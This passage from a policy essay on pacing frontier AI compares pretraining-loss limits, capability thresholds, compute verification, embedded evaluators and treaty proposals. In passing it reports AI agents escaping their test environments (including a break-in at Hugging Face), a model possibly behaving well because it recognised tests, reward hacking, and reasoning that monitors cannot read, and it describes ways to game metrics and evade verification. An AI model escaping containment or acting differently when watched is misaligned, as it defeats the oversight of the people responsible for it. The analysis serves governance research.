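Requiring reports of near misses would give regulators more warning. According to Constantin's description of OpenAI's report, the company saw in late May that models were escaping from their isolated test environment, and it let the evaluation continue. If the law had required OpenAI to report such an escape within 15 days, regulators would have heard about it by mid-June, weeks before the break-in.

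### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts new text after the first stage. If it gives the correct tokens in a text probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, its loss is

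*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss *L* of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* to the power *L*. Here it is 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower is better on both scales.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. On 22 November he published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Models that predict better tend to be better at many things, including things nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it can still distinguish between models that get every question right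 on an ordinary test.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

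Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes shared, conditional thresholds that developers would promise not to pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete goal.

There is little time to set these thresholds. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. If other parties needed six months to check a report and respond, the loss could fall by 0.078 in the meantime. With a buffer of that size above 0.70, developers would have to start reporting at about 0.78, a level GPT-6.2 Astra has already passed.

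### Pachocki's four caveats

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged.

**Companies' figures are hard to compare** because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and the second model seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

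The companies also test their models on different text, so the loss of 0.237 that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, has on Anthropic's data cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.761. The American and Soviet governments had a similar problem until they calibrated their seismic formulas on the same explosions, and AI companies could agree to test their models on the same private text. Even one company's record may contain errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly reflects how the company measured it, although he doubts this.

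A loss figure doesn't measure any particular danger. For example, a loss of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so it is hard to decide which safeguards should apply at that level.

**Loss leaves out everything after pretraining.** Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without any change in its pretraining loss.

Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so loss must have a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 could therefore be a small fraction of the remaining possible reduction or most of it.

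Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the second and fourth caveats, which concern when to apply a limit, because they think AI development should slow down now in any case. That reasoning will not satisfy a government or company that disagrees about the urgency.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The first is that it omits reinforcement learning, and he used OpenAI's own models to show how much that matters. The table combines the models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index combines the results of many tests into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model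 together, so a model does not have to take every test.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had practically identical losses of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

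This objection is strongest for models from 2024 and 2025, when most progress came from reinforcement learning. Since early 2026, loss and capability have improved together, but the relationship is still unstable. METR found that OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster without a similar acceleration in capability scores. If negotiators had used the older models to estimate which loss corresponds to which capability, their estimate would already be wrong.

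Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make the loss look worse than it should. They could change how they end pretraining, give the model an additional training goal, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product could be just as good, and customers do not care about pretraining loss. A low capability score is harder to fake because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

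A developer could hide an improvement in loss by making its model give 3% of the probability to nonsense at every step. Each correct token would then get 97% of its former probability, which would raise the loss by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. That is enough to hide the entire improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI's unreleased model, and the developer could remove the nonsense afterwards without retraining. An auditor who read the code would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

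His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training tasks, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek high scores in ways nobody wanted. In Anthropic's automated audits of its four latest models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better. The scores for bad behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

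Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write before they answer, and OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. The evidence does not show which kind of training is riskier, so a limit on only one could leave the riskier kind unrestricted.

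### Gaming and unused progress

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, give a more extreme example of gaming. A model could be very capable and still give the letter Z zero probability, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite, so it would never reach any limit. They also ask what would count as gaming if a company had a plausible reason to train its model on an objective other than predicting one token at a time. Outside auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

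They are also concerned about progress that developers make but do not use, because a limit on loss does not stop researchers from finding better methods. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a company that held back for a year could then get six times as much out of the same compute. It might quickly make up much of the lost ground once the limit ended, or someone might steal the methods and use them at once. Other ways of slowing down have similar problems. For example, a company that moves computing power from research to other work can move it back.

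Even so, Larsen and colleagues would support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. The limit would still delay more capable models, and the delay is harmful overall only if the later catch-up does more damage than the extra time prevents. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the rules, and they think a first standard would make it easier to add limits on reinforcement learning later. They would be much more enthusiastic if the plan also restricted research into better training methods.

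Starting with an imperfect limit is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as sufficient. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning alone. If so, a limit on loss would not prevent the development that worries them most. Another problem, which Zach Stein-Perlman raised in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If nobody can test whether a threshold's condition has been met, the threshold either becomes a permanent ban or leads to disputes over whether to resume.

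### Capability and risk thresholds

A more direct approach is to assess what a model can do. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for extra safeguards, and a risk threshold is a limit on how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Koessler and colleagues give examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a member of the public to face a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000.

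In theory, risk thresholds are better because they directly concern the harm people want to avoid. But AI risk is hard to estimate, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the long experience engineers use to estimate the failure rate of an aircraft part. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

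Companies have mostly followed the second half of this advice. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for severe risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers now publish frameworks that name intolerable capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

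These thresholds are conditional, since a developer may release a model that crosses one if the safeguards are adequate. The companies usually set the level, run the test and judge the result themselves. The test also has to be too hard for the model. A developer can argue that a model lacks the dangerous ability if it fails most of a difficult test, but a model that solves everything might be capable of much more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests can still show what the best models cannot do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with the skills that AI needs to speed up AI research.

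### Combining the measures

The measures become available at different times and fail in different ways, so each can cover some of the others' gaps.

| Measure | When the developer knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models, such as most Claude models of 2026 |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage | Gains from reinforcement learning, as with o3 |
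| Capability tests | After training | Abilities beyond the hardest test, or ones the model conceals |
| Incident reports | After something goes wrong | Harm that nobody notices, and near misses that the law leaves out |

Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of this research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Measures like these would give some warning of unused progress, because a company storing up better methods still has to use compute to find them.

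If any one of several measures can trigger action, more harmless models will be affected than if the parties relied on just one of those measures. For example, if four measures each give a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, the rule would affect 19% of harmless models. This is acceptable if the action is a report, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and an extra report is a small burden. It would be much harder to accept if each alarm stopped a project.

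Requiring all four measures to agree would instead miss many dangerous models. If each measure detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, all four will do so only 41% of the time, and a developer can avoid reporting by manipulating whichever measure is easiest. It therefore makes sense to require a report when any one measure crosses its threshold, but to stop a project only if further tests also indicate danger. Both calculations assume that the figures are honest, but developers themselves currently supply nearly all of them.

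## Could rival AI developers and states check one another's reports?

Rivals could already check some reports about AI by counting chips, interviewing staff and placing outside evaluators inside companies. It is much harder to confirm what a large cluster of chips has been used for without seeing the models and code its owner most wants to protect.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declarations about the use of computing power are true. Inspectors would check that a developer trained a model in the way it claims, and that published test results belong to that model. The second is to confirm that there are no large undeclared uses, either during a known data centre's idle time or on hidden chips. Before 1991, Iraq passed nuclear checks of the first kind while breaking its promises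 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so their system would not cover smaller users.

### Accounting for computing power

A declaration of computing power would list a developer's chips, their locations and the work they did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could confirm as many entries as possible, then work out whether the unconfirmed chip time was enough for a forbidden training run.

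A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, can do about 1.3×10²⁷ operations in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take up 8% of that, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of the centre's time to rule out such a run.

Because such accounts will never be exact, the parties could set the reporting threshold at about half the level that worries them. If a run of 10²⁶ operations worries them, developers would report every run above 5×10²⁵. A developer that undercounted a run of 10²⁶ by 40% would still have to report it. The parties would also need to add up all the computation that goes into one model, as with split cash deposits.

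Although this buffer is large in operations, a run on 100,000 chips takes only about two weeks to get from the halfway mark to 10²⁶ operations, so developers would have to declare large runs before starting them. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, those gains would also erase a factor-of-two buffer in less than five months.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. Any layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, and the others would make up for its weaknesses. The first three columns of the table follow their assessment, and the last is an inference from how each method works.

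| Layer | What it could establish | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Hard technical problems remain, and insecure chips may need replacing | Almost everything, if the confidential records leaked |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware | Parts of the model and its training data, if a device leaked |
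| Power meters and other sensors, with repeat runs of declared work | Whether the declared work is real and adds up to the total | Needs new sensors and secure clusters for the analysis | How busy a data centre is, and the code and data in the repeat runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a member of staff knows about | Close to ready | Any secrets that a whistleblower reveals along with the violation |
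| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a developer's account | Close to ready | Research plans and the names of key people |
| National intelligence | Violations at both known and hidden sites | In use for other weapons | Whatever the spies find, with no agreed restriction |

The repeat runs work like the spot checks of missiles under New START. A developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a stretch of training between two copies, repeat it and check whether they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They would have to repeat the training in a cluster that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need ways to detect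 code and data designed to pass the test.

The methods that depend on people are simpler, but they work less well when fewer people know about a violation. If 200 people work on a secret project, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. AI could therefore weaken these methods, because a developer that hands more of its research to AI agents needs fewer human accomplices.

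Several weak layers of verification can make a fairly strong system if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 88% of the time. The three that depend on people (whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence) would expose it 66% of the time on their own. These figures assume that the layers are independent, but a small and loyal staff would weaken all three of the layers that depend on people at once.

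Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every practical difficulty they identified, including tactics that could be used to evade the checks. They still expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. As one safeguard, they would require several parties to approve the use of any device that can shut chips down as well as monitor them.

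### Access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. They judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. But they thought states with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

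Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world would be a less intrusive way to locate it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This method would reveal only the chip's general location, but it would not work if someone could copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting what a group of chips can do, so that inspectors have less to watch. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mainly send out text. Each group might have, say, 128 chips, with fast connections between them but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code,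 and the change would probably require only minor modifications to existing equipment.

Requiring slow connections in large clusters is one of the more promising ideas for rivals because it largely avoids the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman described. However, it would also prevent developers from using those clusters for legitimate training. It could therefore help enforce a limit on training, but it would be too restrictive for an agreement that required only reports.

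### What changes when strong models need less computing power

Both proposals focus on large amounts of computing power, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how the search would change if the number of operations needed to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today fell sixfold each year. It assumes the same chips as before and allows 90 days for training.

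| | Operations needed | Chips needed | Share of a 100,000-chip centre's yearly work to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 92% |
| After one year | 1.7×10²⁵ | 5,400 | 98.7% |
| After two years | 2.8×10²⁴ | 890 | 99.8% |

By the second year, the project would be too small for the system Baker and colleagues designed. It could also fit into the unexplained time of a large data centre whose records were almost complete. Scher and Thiergart foresaw part of this problem, listing more efficient training and methods that let distant clusters work together among the main difficulties. They thought inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, which would mean many more inspections of organizations that pose no danger.

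They recommend tracking the chips instead of looking for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it from there. Similar choke points have helped to control nuclear material, but the chip count must be extremely accurate. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9% of them, the missing 1,000 would be enough for the project in the table's last row. Chips sold before the tracking began would be even harder to find.

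A small hidden cluster might matter less if everyone else also becomes more efficient, because the large, declared clusters would by then be training much stronger models and the cheater would be about two years behind. That lag would somewhat reassure a state that fears a rival's decisive lead. It would not reduce the danger of a hidden model that can help someone make a pathogen, since that danger does not depend on how good other models are.

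Rivals could also monitor each other's research. The fall in the table's figures depends on better training methods, and developers find them through experiments that need staff and chips. A state that could see how much work a rival was putting into these experiments would have some warning of a jump in efficiency. But methods can also spread through publications, theft or people who change jobs, and a state that obtained them this way might do little research for its rivals to observe.

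### Three measurements of AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements, which cover the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the reasoning behind each.

The first measurement is meant to show when AI moves from collaborating with researchers to leading them, such as by choosing which research to pursue. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Oversight matters because one agent may pass work to dozens of others, so a person who approves the original task may not know what all the agents do.

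Computing power is the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and inspectors could compare a company's figures with its chips and electricity use. The 26% depends more on judgement. Two companies with identical working habits could report different shares if they disagreed about when an AI is leading, so they would need common definitions and someone to apply them consistently.

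Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down together. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements and to give them access to data and internal systems comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators who work inside a company in this way are called embedded evaluators. They let rival companies check one another indirectly, without sending staff into each other's offices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and Anthropic, which Amodei runs, committed to that step without waiting for others. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

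Until recently, outsiders usually tested only finished models that were about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk during that time depends partly on how well the company supervises it. Some models can also recognize a test and behave better when they do. Apollo Research is paid to test AI models and is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in is a strong example in support of it.

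On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

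OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to provide employee-level access. An evaluator that works at two rival companies could measure both in the same way, making their figures easier to compare. It would also hold both companies' secrets, and a leak could end the arrangement.

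Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that access achieves little unless evaluators also have enough staff and the company takes their findings into account when it makes decisions. Apollo Research wants evaluators to try to prove or disprove each specific safety claim a developer makes, much as an arms inspector checks a declaration. Unlike with arms inspections, however, the company chooses the evaluators and can end their visit.

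### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already spent two months studying Anthropic's internal data when the company made its October announcement. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw figures on training, computing power, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

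METR's access was limited. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied largely on records and accounts that Anthropic supplied.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate from capability scores was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

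METR's staff also compared their findings with Anthropic's own report. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private data, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

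The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

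As with the 150-kiloton limit on Soviet tests, the measurement was too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below the threshold. A separate reporting threshold at 1.5 would have avoided much of the dispute, because Anthropic would have had to share its data well before anyone needed to decide whether the speed-up had reached two.

### Why most of the best evidence stayed secret

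Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

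Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its speed would help any other company trying to do the same. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from secrecy, and readers cannot tell which redactions prevented a dangerous race and which protected its business. McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress, which outsiders need to judge how long the acceleration could last. He praises Anthropic for allowing the study and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

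According to the website Globaia, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusions. The check resembled one of the three measurements the company had proposed in September. A company can withdraw from a voluntary check at any time, but a binding agreement would at least make withdrawal a violation.

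Redactions matter less for a reporting threshold than for a full public assessment, because the other parties may need to know only whether a figure is above the agreed level. An evaluator can tell them this without explaining how the company reached that figure. But they will believe the answer only if they trust the evaluator, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust an American non-profit that an American company invited in.

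Argentina and Brazil dealt with this problem by letting each country's experts inspect the other's nuclear plants. American and Chinese evaluators could similarly work in pairs inside the leading companies of both countries. But the Argentine and Brazilian inspectors already knew how to enrich uranium, while an AI evaluator might learn how to build a stronger model.

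## Do AI companies and governments favour shared limits or a central authority?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say AI companies should accept shared limits, but neither is asking for a world authority to impose them. Governments have agreed to much less. The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, and the United States and China have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents but have not said which incidents count. Proposals for stronger international control come mainly from researchers.

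### Agreements among developers

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and senior figures from Meta and Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

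They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed one such mechanism three years earlier in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. In the mildest version, only public pressure would hold developers to the plan. In stronger versions, they would sign an agreement, share a single auditor or face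 a legal duty to pause.

The scheme gives a developer a reason not to look too hard for dangers, because finding one would force it to stop work. A shared auditor would reduce that temptation. Competition law is another obstacle, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledged. Companies that agree to hold back their products can look much like a cartel, even if their motive is safety.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, returned to the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on conditional thresholds for how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer could pass a threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. The permitted level could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

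Their best argument is that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models when one of its agents broke out of its test environment. The company says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Under a shared rule, its rivals would have had to pause in the same circumstances.

In their proposal, Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, and think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they do not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls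 the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

This is a little harsh, because a company that took the promise seriously would sometimes have to stop. But each company would decide for itself whether it had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, so nobody could show that it had broken the promise. The lack of someone to check may be the easiest gap to fill, because METR already has arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

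### Private certification

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private organizations certify AI developers. The government would license and oversee these organizations. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

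Private certifiers could probably hire experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency. They would also have less power than an agency, and a developer unhappy with one certifier could go to another. But that choice is the plan's main weakness, because certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. The government would need enough expertise to recognize careless certifiers and would have to withdraw their licences.

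The reward would also attract some developers much more than others. Suppose a large company faces a 1% chance each year of paying $2 billion in damages. Protection from that risk is worth about $20 million a year. A start-up with the same chance of causing the same harm, but only $50 million to lose, would value the protection at no more than $500,000 a year. If certification cost $5 million, the large company would apply and the start-up would not. Since everyone's safety may depend on the least careful developer, a voluntary system could miss the companies that most need checking.

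### A speed limit in federal law

A law would bind developers whether or not they wanted to join. A few hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing frontier development as a whole. He still opposes stopping AI development, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable. He also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

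The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

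The table shows the maximum number of model generations a developer could produce in a year under different waiting periods. It assumes that each model builds the next and cannot start until the wait is over.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 days | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

If a new model takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, a developer could produce about 18 generations a year with no wait, more than ten with a 14-day wait, and about three with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's own rule is therefore a useful trial of the procedure but does little to slow progress.

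A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on capabilities, because embedded evaluators could look up when a model finished training and when researchers first used it. But a developer could release a series of small updates and argue that none was a new frontier model, so the law would have to count them together, as banks must do with split cash deposits. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much each model can improve on the last, so it could encourage fewer, larger jumps in capability.

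An American law would not bind developers in China, so Amodei proposes that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while maintaining its export controls on AI chips. China might see this as a request to accept limits while its rival keeps an advantage, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

### Who gains from a slower race?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to giving Amodei so much influence over the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race. He was objecting to an earlier essay, which Altman and Elon Musk had received favourably. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have since met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

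The objection about market power applies to some limits more than others. A ceiling on capability lets slower companies catch up with the leader, while a waiting period for everyone tends to preserve the leader's advantage. If Karpf is right about who is ahead, Anthropic has proposed a limit that suits a leader, and OpenAI has proposed one that suits a close follower. Each company may sincerely think its design is safer, but their competing interests are a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies choose the rule.

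Amodei accepts that Anthropic's position involves a tension. He argues that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's latest restraint has not obviously done it much financial harm. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a binding rule would cost.

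### Two designs for a treaty

In 2025, researchers published two detailed proposals for an agreement that would bind developers in several countries. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

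| | Conditional AI safety treaty | Agreement to prevent premature superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | A level of training compute above which development needs close oversight | Developers report training above 10²² operations and may not exceed 10²⁴ |
| **Who sets it** | The member states, in a treaty that can adapt to new research | A coalition of states led by the United States and China |
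| **Who checks** | A network of national AI safety institutes, which oversees audits of models, security and management | A joint technical body that tracks chips and how people use them, with help from national intelligence |
| **Who enforces** | The network can order a pause, which governments would have to carry out | Each member bans the work at home, and members may act against violators, with sabotage or force as a last resort |

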